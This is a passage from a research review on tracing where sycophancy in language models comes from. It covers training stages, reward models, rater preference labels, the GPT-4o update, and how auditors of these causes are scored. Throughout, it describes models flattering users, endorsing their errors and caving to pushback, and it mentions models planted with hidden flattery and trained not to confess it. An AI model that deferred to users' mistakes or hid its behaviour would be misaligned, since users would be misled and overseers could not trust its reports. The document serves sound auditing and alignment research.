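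Huang and Cai got a different answer when they examined which stories a model gives way on. The base models did little to improve predictions of this pattern in the released models once a model's unpressured answers were taken into account. Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, and another model trained from the same base removed 19%. This is weaker evidence than retraining, because a checkpoint close to the end of training should predict the final model well anyway. But it means pre-training could explain how much a model gives way while post-training explains which stories it gives way on.

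One training stage can also push related behaviors in opposite directions. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often warmth displaces the user's goal in a model's advice. On one group of test questions, this happened 52.3% of the time in both the base model and the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B, but only 13.8% of the time after DPO. Yao and colleagues found that the same model gave in to pushback more after DPO.

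### Scoring datasets against a sycophancy direction

Benchmarks can show when a behavior appeared but not which data produced it. To investigate the data, Yang and colleagues used the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For 450 opinion questions from the Perez benchmark, they recorded the activations for the answer that agrees with the user and for the one that disagrees. The average difference between the two, scaled to length one, is the sycophancy direction $\hat v$.

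To check that the direction affects behavior, they added it to the activations while each model responded to 20 prompts designed to elicit agreement. A judge scored the responses for sycophancy out of 100. Adding the direction raised the score from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3. Subtracting it, however, lowered OLMo 3's score to 16.

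They then scored samples from each training dataset by projection, which measures how far an example's activations lie along the direction:

$$s(x) = (\bar a(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat v$$

Here $\bar a(x)$ is the average activation over the scored text of example $x$, and $\mu$ is the average over all the scored training data, so an average example scores zero. SFT and preference data had similar scores. They tied at 0.025 in SmolLM3, preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052), and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001).

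The models trained on far more SFT examples than preference pairs. SmolLM3 made five passes over 1.44 million SFT examples but only one over 169,000 preference pairs, a 43-fold difference. The ratio was 17 for OLMo 3 and 7 for Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

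That inference is weaker than the benchmark results, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that projection scores do not establish causes. The top-ranked datasets are a reason to doubt it. The highest-scoring dataset is a set of summaries for SmolLM3 and a set of school mathematics problems about invented people for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In a typical OLMo 3 example, a Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report, and there is no mistaken user for the model to agree with. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples often name people and use words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. The Tülu 3 ranking is also unstable. When the researchers repeated the scoring with a direction taken from the base model, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18, compared with 0.91 for OLMo 3.

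Multiplying similar scores by the number of examples does not give a total amount of sycophancy either, because zero on this scale is the average example and a different reference point would change the totals. The calculation also treats a preference pair like an SFT example, although DPO learns from the difference between two responses. In all three families, the chosen responses scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones, so preference training favors the direction.

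How much sycophancy a dataset produces can depend heavily on the training method. When Blank and colleagues used the chosen responses from OLMo 3's preference data for SFT instead of DPO, sycophancy rose less than half as much. The prompts and preferred responses were the same, so counting and scoring the examples would not have predicted the difference.

### Sycophancy inherited from the models that wrote the data

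Blank and colleagues also have the strongest evidence for naming a dataset as the cause, because they retrained the model. OLMo 3's preference data consists mainly of two sets of equal size. In one, Qwen3-32B's response always wins over that of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models. Training on the judged set alone produced less than half the rise in sycophancy that the full dataset did. Training on the large-versus-small set alone raised the sycophancy rate to 35%, more than the full dataset did. When the researchers reversed the labels in that set, so that the small model's response always won, the rate fell to 0.6%, below the SFT checkpoint's 12%.

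The pairs contain no open examples of a model caving in to pushback. The sycophancy seems to come from the models that wrote them, since Qwen3-32B gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models would write response $y$. Training on this reward favors whatever the first model does more than the second, including behavior that never appears in the data. Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

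This kind of inheritance complicates the case against preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that a sizable part of the SFT data in their three model families was written by frontier models that had themselves been through preference training. Tülu 3's sycophancy might therefore have entered through its SFT data and still come partly from the preference training of another company's model.

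Yang and colleagues could not trace this upstream influence, because the frontier developers do not publish their training recipes. As a preliminary check, they scored Reddit replies written by people and ranked by readers, which scored lower than either the SFT or the preference data. This is weak evidence, because human-written replies also differ in style from model-written ones. A better test would be to rewrite the SFT responses using a model without preference training, then repeat the training. Until someone does that, an answer key should specify which models' preference training it refers to. "RLHF" is a poor answer for Tülu 3's pushback sycophancy if it refers to Tülu 3's own DPO stage, and an untested one if it refers to the training of the models that wrote the data.

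No stage is the right answer for every model and benchmark. DPO is a good answer for OLMo 3 under bare pushback, where it raised the rate from 12% to 32%, but it is mostly wrong for OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, where RLVR and SFT each added more. In its tentative account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also cites changes in the reward.

### Guessing the stage

An auditor can nevertheless score well by always giving the usual answer. Suppose a benchmark has 20 sycophantic models and the key is "preference training" for 16 of them. Constant guessing will score 80%. A method that scores 85% has identified one more model than that. One way to correct for guessing is to calculate how much of the available room above the no-access baseline $b$ a method's score $a$ has covered:

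$$\text{skill} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

The skill here is 0.25. If the benchmark instead had five models for each of four stages, always guessing the same stage would score 25%, and a method that scored 85% would have a skill of 0.80.

For a fair baseline, the same auditor should answer the same question under the same scoring rules. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) follows this principle when it compares tools for uncovering a model's secrets, varying only the information each tool gives the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues use a different kind of control, a default agent that can chat with the target model but has no special tools. It found the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs, compared with 58.0% with the best tool. This comparison shows how much a tool improves on conversation alone, but it doesn't measure how much an investigation adds to general knowledge.

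Some details matter much more when auditors look for a training stage than when they look for a hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues allow ten guesses, enough to list every stage of a typical training run, so a stage audit should accept only one. An auditor that recognizes OLMo 3 and knows its published results can answer from memory, so researchers should tell the baseline auditor the model's name only if they tell the other auditors. The usual answer may also change. An auditor trained on papers from late 2026 might guess SFT, so researchers should measure the baseline again for each new auditor.

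The other control is to include models for which the usual answer, "preference training", is wrong. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes a simple one, fine-tuned on sycophantic responses until it was sycophantic more than 90% of the time. The planted "Flattery" and "Defer-To-Users" models of Sheshadri and colleagues would also work. However, they started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through preference training, so the answer key should cover only the increase in sycophancy over that model. For half of these models, the training against confessing used responses marked as good or bad, and the good ones included demonstrations of the planted behavior, so "preference training" would be partly right.

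The Tülu 3 models that Blank and colleagues retrained would make a harder test. In the official version, DPO slightly lowered sycophancy, so the behavior must have come from an earlier stage. The researchers then kept the SFT checkpoint and the DPO prompts but had Qwen3-32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and DPO more than doubled the sycophancy rate. The two models are identical up to the end of SFT, but an auditor who answers "RLHF" for both will be right only about the second.

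## Naming what the reward model rewards

A developer can know which training stage made an assistant more sycophantic without knowing what that stage taught it. If the cause was preference training, some property of the sycophantic responses probably raised their score, and an auditor can try to name that property. In the running example, the reward model scores responses that agree with the user's error above responses that correct it. For a model trained with DPO, an auditor can describe the implied reward in the same way.

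An answer at this level should meet three conditions. The auditor has to distinguish the feature from properties that often accompany it, such as warmth, length and confidence. Changing the feature alone has to change the reward. That change in reward has to predict how sycophancy changes when a developer optimizes a model against the reward. The last condition is necessary because a reward model might give a small bonus for agreement and a much larger one for well-explained corrections, in which case optimization would make the assistant less sycophantic.

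Some tools look for sycophancy inside the finished assistant instead. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes searching Neuronpedia, a public database of model features, for the word "sycophantic", which returned 50 features for each of three assistants. Features like these, or the sycophancy direction that Yang and colleagues computed, can show how an assistant represents agreement, and strengthening them may even make it agree more. But neither result is about the reward, since a model that learned to flatter from SFT examples alone, with no reward model, could have the same direction inside it.

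### Separating agreement from its companions

The obvious check is to take a set of responses and compare the average score of those that agree with the average score of those that correct. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why this can mislead. If the agreeing responses also happen to be warmer or better formatted, the comparison credits agreement with the effect of warmth or formatting. The auditor needs the average treatment effect, which is the average change in reward when agreement changes and everything else stays fixed:

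$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y^{(1)}) - r(x, y^{(0)})\big]$$

Here $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(0)}$ are the agreeing and correcting versions of one response. Usually only one version exists. A language model can write the other, but it tends to make unrequested edits, such as fixing typos. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice. They would turn a correcting response into an agreeing one, turn that back into a correction, and compare the two rewrites. Typos don't affect this comparison because neither rewrite has them.

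They prove that the estimate is unbiased if the unrequested edits do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward independently of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for agreement. A model that rewrites a correction as agreement will probably add warmth, then remove it when it rewrites the agreement as a correction, so the warmth will not cancel as the typos do.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test four reward models and three language-model judges. The sycophancy test used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People favored the more sycophantic version about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. The judges favored it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, which matters because many preference labels now come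 from such judges.

These figures can reflect a reward for flattery as well as for agreement with an error. In one sample pair, the user asks about the health benefits of exercise, and the sycophantic version calls the question insightful and says the user is absolutely right to ask. The user has made no mistake, so a higher score for that version would be a reward for flattery.

Confidence also tends to accompany agreement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five reward models identified the correct answer 22.6% less often on average when it began with an expression of uncertainty. A reward model might therefore score a hedged correction below a confident endorsement because of the hedge.

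To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it 24% to 63% of the time.

The reward model with the 63% rate, an older one based on DeBERTa, favored correct suggestions only 60% of the time, although it had chosen the correct answer to every one of these questions when no suggestion was given. Much of its apparent deference may therefore be instability. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI gives clearer evidence of a reward for agreement, because it favored the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% when the user was wrong.

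Fein and colleagues also tried to remove agreement from inside the reward models. They computed a direction from average activations, much as Yang and colleagues did, and subtracted it from every activation. This reduced biases involving length and hedging, but it could not reduce endorsement of errors without also reducing endorsement of correct claims or causing other trade-offs. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals. The result is also consistent with the models rewarding agreement in general, whether or not the user is right. An auditor should specify whether a model rewards agreement in general or agreement with errors, because the expected side effects of a repair differ.

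### From a reward gap to a change in behavior

Shapira and colleagues give a theory connecting a reward feature to the assistant's behavior. For a single prompt in which the user states something false, let $A$ be 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user, and let $p$ be the SFT model's probability of agreeing. Let $k = 1/\beta$, so a larger $k$ means stronger optimization. The exact solution to the RLHF problem multiplies each response's original probability by a weight, $e^{kr}$, then divides by the average weight, $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{kr}]$, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

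The new agreement rate is therefore the old average of $A e^{kr}$ divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old rate gives the covariance theorem:

$$\text{new rate} - \text{old rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\, e^{kr}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

In the second form, $m_1$ is the average weight among agreeing responses and $m_0$ is the average among correcting ones. Sycophancy rises on this prompt exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, optimization changes little when the SFT model almost never or almost always endorses the error.

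When optimization is weak, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, so the rate changes by approximately $k\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$, the mean reward gap, is the average reward for agreeing responses minus the average for correcting ones. If the gap is positive, a little optimization will increase sycophancy.

The last step connects the gap to preference labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If raters' preferences fit that model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the gap equals the average log odds in favor of agreement across mixed pairs:

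$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. Shapira and colleagues call $B$ the mixed-pair bias statistic.

Suppose an SFT model agrees with a particular error 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 1. Of its corrections, 90% are blunt and score 0, while 10% explain the mistake fully and score 3. Corrections average 0.3, so the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting is 0.7. Raters whose preferences match these scores would choose agreement over a blunt correction 73% of the time, but over a full explanation only 12% of the time. The log odds of these choices are 1 and −2. Weighted by the share of each kind of correction, they also average 0.7.

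| Optimization strength $k$ | Average weight, agreeing | Average weight, correcting | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 31.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 34.4% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 41.24 | 7.1% |

The positive gap correctly predicts a rise under weak optimization, but strong optimization reverses that rise. The full explanations are rare, but their weight grows as $e^{3k}$, so they eventually dominate. Shapira and colleagues use an example of the same form to prove that this reversal can happen. An auditor who reports a positive gap should therefore say how strong the optimization was, or compare the average weights directly.

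The optimization method matters too. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the developer draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. In the invented case, an agreeing response is kept if the sample contains at least one agreeing response and no full explanation, which has probability $0.93^N - 0.63^N$. The agreement rate is 59% when $N$ is 4 and 10% when $N$ is 32.

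Measuring the gap is safer than counting how often agreement wins, because agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 65% of the time, and the other 10% beat it once in a thousand comparisons. Agreement then wins 58.5% of these comparisons, but its average log odds are −0.13, so the reward model scores it lower on average. Even $B$ can mislead if the preferences don't fit a single scale. Shapira and colleagues constructed a set of four responses for which $B$ is 0.32 but the gap in the fitted reward is −0.07.

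### A gap on some prompts only

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user doubted the model's answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first.

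The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The correcting responses therefore scored higher on most prompts. "The reward model rewards agreement" is too broad an answer for reward models like these, because agreement raises the score on only some prompts. An average over all prompts can hide this effect. If the gap were +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest, the average would be −0.3, and an auditor might conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy. A good answer includes the kinds of prompts where the gap is positive, such as questions where the misconception is common or the user sounds sure. Those two examples are guesses, since Shapira and colleagues broke their results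 down only by type of challenge, source dataset and reward model.

To test the prediction about behavior, they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ sampling to a separate SFT model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. The same SFT model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that the gap predicts behavior on prompts like these, although some success was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the winning responses. The check cannot show that agreement itself earned the higher scores, because the instruction to support the user may also have made the responses more encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Rewriting each response twice, as in RATE, would help control for length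 but perhaps not for warmth.

### The Claude 2 preference model

Sharma and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023 on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model had been trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They tracked three forms of sycophancy: feedback that follows the user's stated opinion of a text, answers that follow the user's guess, and analyses that repeat the user's mistaken attribution of a poem.

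Best-of-$N$ sampling, with up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3, reduced sycophancy in answers and poem attributions. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 used the same reward model, but sycophancy in feedback and poem attributions increased during that training. The starting models, training prompts and optimization methods all differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these explains the opposite results for poem attributions.

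For comparison, the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of every conversation that the reward model scored. Best-of-$N$ sampling with these scores produced consistently less sycophantic responses than sampling with the original scores. So even where optimizing against the original reward reduced sycophancy, some avoidable sycophancy remained.

In another experiment, the team collected 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive responses endorsing them. The reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the endorsement usually lost, though it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure therefore reflects a reward for detail as well as a reward for agreement. Sharma and colleagues also found from the preference labels that raters rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement,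 which could explain why optimization had mixed effects.

### Changing one weight and training again

Of this work, an experiment with a reward whose parts people can read comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 behaviors and used 89 of them. A language model scores each response on every behavior, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. They fitted the weights to rankings that three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, made with the constitution as a guide.

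To score the rubric's sycophancy item, the grader compares a response with fresh responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and judges whether the substance has changed. This separates deference from sincere agreement better than reading one response could. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on it was negative only for GPT-OSS. It was near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma, so an auditor who answered "the reward favors sycophancy" for all three models would have been right only about Gemma.

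Gaebler and colleagues then increased the penalty on sycophancy and left the other weights alone. For each prompt, they picked the candidate response with the highest reward, then fine-tuned each model on those responses. To measure the effect, they asked each model to rate a text out of five after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank in all three models. It also shrank for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

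The GPT-OSS result shows that this kind of test can mislead an auditor. The model's fitted reward already penalized sycophancy, so it was not encouraging the behavior, yet a stronger penalty still reduced sycophancy. A repair can therefore work by adding a restraint without removing the cause. To test whether a reward for sycophancy is the cause, a developer should set its weight to zero and retrain, and only then consider making the weight negative. For Gemma, setting the weight to zero would remove the suspected cause.

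The experiment also relied on choosing from fixed sets of responses, and Gaebler and colleagues note that reinforcement learning might find ways around the rubric. Most reward models also have no weight labeled "sycophancy". An auditor can practice on models with a planted feature. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) created an artificial link between the phrase "Yes, you are right." and correct answers, trained a reward model and an assistant on the data, and looked for the phrase in the assistant's responses. The auditor knows for certain which feature was planted, but a fixed phrase is much easier to isolate than agreement that can take any wording.

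### GPT-4o and the lost restraint

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is harder to score because no single feature explains its sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. OpenAI says that a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable responses, combined with other changes to weaken the influence of the primary signal, which had limited sycophancy.

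An invented example shows how two such changes can combine. The SFT model agrees with errors 30% of the time, and optimization strength is 2. Agreement scores 1 point lower than correction on the primary signal, and the thumbs signal, after the developer's weighting, adds 0.8 points to agreement's score.

| Reward | Gap in favor of agreement | Agreement rate after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal at full weight | −1.0 | 5.5% |
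| Primary signal at 60% weight | −0.6 | 11.4% |
| Primary signal at full weight, plus thumbs | −0.2 | 22.3% |
| Primary signal at 60% weight, plus thumbs | +0.2 | 39.0% |

Weakening the primary signal alone adds about 6 points, and adding the thumbs signal alone adds about 17. Together they add about 34, which is 11 more than the sum of their separate effects. With either change alone, the reward still favors correction. A developer who tested them separately, without a measure of sycophancy, could easily approve both. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and its trials with a small number of users had looked positive.

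Whether an answer should pass depends on which two models the key compares. If the key compares the final model with the SFT model, "the combined reward scored agreement above correction" correctly explains the increase in sycophancy in the invented case. If it compares the new release with the previous one, that answer is too vague because it doesn't identify what changed. A full answer would be that the new signal favored agreement and that the update also weakened a signal that had penalized it. "The thumbs signal rewarded agreement" is true but explains only part of the rise, so an auditor who presents it as sufficient should not get a full pass.

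A weakened restraint is as much a cause as a new incentive. It meets the interventionist definition because restoring the primary signal to full weight would lower the rate, here from 39% to 22%. But an auditor who searches the final reward only for features that raise the score could easily miss it, because the relevant feature is a penalty that has shrunk. Finding it requires comparing the final reward with the previous version.

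Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in such a table for the real GPT-4o, because the company published no runs with each change made separately. Researchers who use the case as a test should therefore accept any answer consistent with OpenAI's tentative account and treat any answer that contradicts it as unresolved. An auditor who blames the chatbot's memory feature may have found a contributing cause, but memory is not a reward feature, so it belongs in a different part of the answer key.

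### Reading a reward model with sparse autoencoders

All the tests so far begin with a suspected feature, but sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder converts a reward model's activations at some layer into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original activations. Each position in the list is a feature. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, describe what the texts have in common, then delete the feature and see how the reward changes.

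Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a reward model of about 7 billion parameters. They trained six autoencoders on different layers, each with about 32,000 features. Deleting every feature in turn would have been slow, so they used a linear approximation to pick the 300 with the largest estimated effects, then deleted those one at a time.

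Some of the features concern agreement with the user. Adding words saying that the user was right and the assistant was wrong raised the reward considerably in conversations about simple facts, such as the capital of France or the number of planets. Deleting three features, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right", lowered the reward but did not remove the whole increase, so these features cause only part of the reward for giving in.

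That is evidence for the second condition, since deleting the features changed the score. It is weaker evidence for the first, because the features respond to stock phrases of apology and concession, and a response can endorse an error without using any of them. Riggs and Brinkmann did not optimize an assistant against the altered reward, so the third condition is untested. They also searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 160,000. The reward model was weak even for its time, and another of its features strongly lowered the score for web addresses.

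Later work builds the autoencoder into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, train one on activations from the middle of a language model, discard the later layers, and compute the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight learned from preference pairs. An auditor can read off exactly how much each feature contributed to a score, and a developer can change one weight. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, ahead of the larger models in the comparison. When the researchers changed the weight of a safety feature, the scores of safe responses to safety prompts rose and the other scores hardly moved.

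The arithmetic is exact, but a feature's label, such as "ethical considerations", is a hypothesis about what the feature detects, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after reading texts that activated each feature. *SAFER* (2025) describes a related method that selects the features whose activation differs most between chosen and rejected responses and asks GPT-4o to rate their relevance to safety. The same steps could produce a list of candidate agreement features, but each would still need a test with rewritten responses, because chosen and rejected responses may also differ in warmth. Both projects concentrated on safety, so they show that the approach can work for a reward feature, but not that it works for agreement.

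It is also unclear how much the autoencoder adds to simpler methods. A commenter on Riggs and Brinkmann's post pointed out that researchers can read high-scoring responses, notice that many contain "thank you", add the phrase to other responses and see whether the score rises. Riggs replied that features help researchers generate hypotheses and notice when an edit has accidentally changed something else. Neither had compared the two approaches. A fair test for agreement would give one auditor the autoencoder and another only the scored responses, then compare how accurately each predicts the prompts on which optimization increases sycophancy.

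## Naming a class of rater judgments

If a reward model scores agreement above correction, it probably learned to do so from its preference labels, and an auditor can try to describe the labels responsible. An answer at this level should pick out some of the training labels by the kind of pair and the raters' choice, as "raters chose agreement over correction in mixed pairs" does. Anyone with the data could go through the 20,000 pairs in the running example and decide which labels fit that description. "Raters were biased" is too vague for anyone to sort the labels by it.

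A good answer also gives a rate, such as "raters chose agreement in 60% of mixed pairs." If an auditor mentions the 1,200 labels that favor agreement but not the 800 that favor correction, the raters look unanimous, even if the auditor describes each of the 1,200 correctly.

### Matching descriptions by the pairs they select

Two auditors may describe the same labels in different words, so comparing an answer's wording with the key's is a poor way to score it. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, treat a description as a test that each text passes or fails, and use a language model to check. They developed a method that sorts texts into clusters and describes each cluster, then tried it on encyclopedia entries whose topics they already knew. For the topic "athlete" the method produced "sports", and for "artist" it produced "music". Both answers scored 0.50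 for similarity of wording. But when scored by the entries they fit, "sports" was an almost perfect match (0.98) and "music" a poor one (0.37), since many artists are not musicians.

The overlap score here is called F1. If $K$ is the set of labels in the answer key and $D$ is the set that the auditor's description selects, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|K \cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|K \cap D|}{|K|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|K \cap D|}{|K| + |D|}.$$

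A description loses precision when it selects labels outside the key and recall when it misses labels in the key. Suppose the key for the running example is the 1,200 labels that favor agreeing with an error. Four invented answers would score as follows.

| Auditor's description | Labels selected | Of those, in the key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters rewarded deference to a mistaken user | 1,150 | 1,100 | 96% | 92% | 0.94 |
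| Raters chose praise over correction of the user's own work | 900 | 900 | 100% | 75% | 0.86 |
| Raters chose the response that agreed more with the user | 6,200 | 1,200 | 19% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Raters chose the warmer response | 6,000 | 1,000 | 17% | 83% | 0.28 |

"The response that agreed more with the user" sounds close to the key but scores badly, because it also selects 5,000 pairs in which the user was right.

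The same checker should apply both the key's description and the auditor's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave three language models identical instructions for flagging inappropriate agreement and ran them on the same 28,402 responses. How often the models flagged responses and agreed with one another implies F1 scores of only about 0.60 to 0.70. If one model sorted the pairs for the key and another sorted them for the answer, an auditor could repeat the key word for word and still lose about a third of the marks.

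It also helps to compute the overlap on new pairs. If users in this dataset happen to write "my" whenever they ask about their own work, the description "prompts containing the word *my*" will select the right labels here but may select quite different ones in another dataset.

### The regression behind the usual answer

The usual answer at this level is that raters like agreement, and much of the evidence for it comes from a regression by Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. For feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if response A has more of it, $-1$ if response B does, and 0 if they are similar. The model is

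$$p(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the effect of feature $i$. Before seeing the data, the model treats each effect as probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out labels correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature had a large effect, and the strongest raised the chance that raters preferred a response from 50% to about 56%. To test the effects' stability, Sharma and colleagues refitted the model on six subsets of the data and also tried removing features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but authoritativeness was stronger in some of these runs.

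These effects are estimated with everything else held equal, which limits what they can show about sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the user's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were true. In a mixed pair, the agreeing response is also the less truthful one, so the effects of agreement and truthfulness offset each other. Suppose agreement alone raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56% ($\alpha = 0.24$) and truthfulness alone raises it to 55% ($\alpha = 0.20$). A response that agrees with the user's error then wins only 51% of the time. The regression is good evidence that raters reward agreement when two responses are otherwise alike, but the key needs to settle a different question, which is whether raters choose agreement over a correction.

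### Valid claims, invalid claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between responses that usually come from different models, and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries. A language model identified the claims that users made, judged whether each was valid, and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. This left 41,783 graded examples. The gap is how often raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

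| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap for inappropriate agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Two other graders also found positive gaps in all three datasets, although the graders often disagreed about individual pairs. Much of the preference was for appropriate agreement. For valid factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

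For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only groups with more than 100 comparisons. With 100, the sampling error would be around 7 points, so the −2.3 may not differ from zero, but the +23.4 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in Chatbot Arena, voters slightly favored the less agreeable response when a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement. When the stakes were higher, the overall gap roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell in HH-RLHF, from 12.5 to 2.9.

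"Raters like agreement" is therefore too broad for an answer key. For a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, "voters favored validation of users' invalid moral claims" is more informative and gives an auditor a prediction to test. The same answer would probably be wrong for a model trained on Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That is a fair description of raters, but a small overall gap can still have a large effect on a model. In the running example, 6% of all labels favor agreement with an error, 4% favor correction, and the other 90% compare responses that don't differ in this respect. This 2-point gap was enough to raise the sycophancy rate from 30% to 50%. As Shapira and colleagues point out, only mixed pairs can create a reward gap between agreement and correction, so the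 other pairs shrink the average gap without reducing what the model learns from the mixed ones.

In HH-RLHF, only the preferred response was flagged for inappropriate agreement in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response in 6.4%. So when only one response was flagged, raters preferred it 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50.4% in Community Alignment. Under the same simplified calculation, with the running example's starting rate and optimization strength, these preferences would raise sycophancy from 30% to about 45%, 40% and 31%, respectively. These results are only illustrative because the calculation assumes that the reward depends only on sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so the real effects are unknown.

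They also suggest that correct labels might contribute to sycophancy. If users are right most of the time, a reward model can learn from correct judgments to score agreement highly, and then do so even when the user is wrong. The class of judgments responsible would then include labels that no one should reverse. A developer could test this by retraining with fewer of the pairs in which raters rightly chose agreement and measuring whether sycophancy falls.

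### Finding classes without a hypothesis

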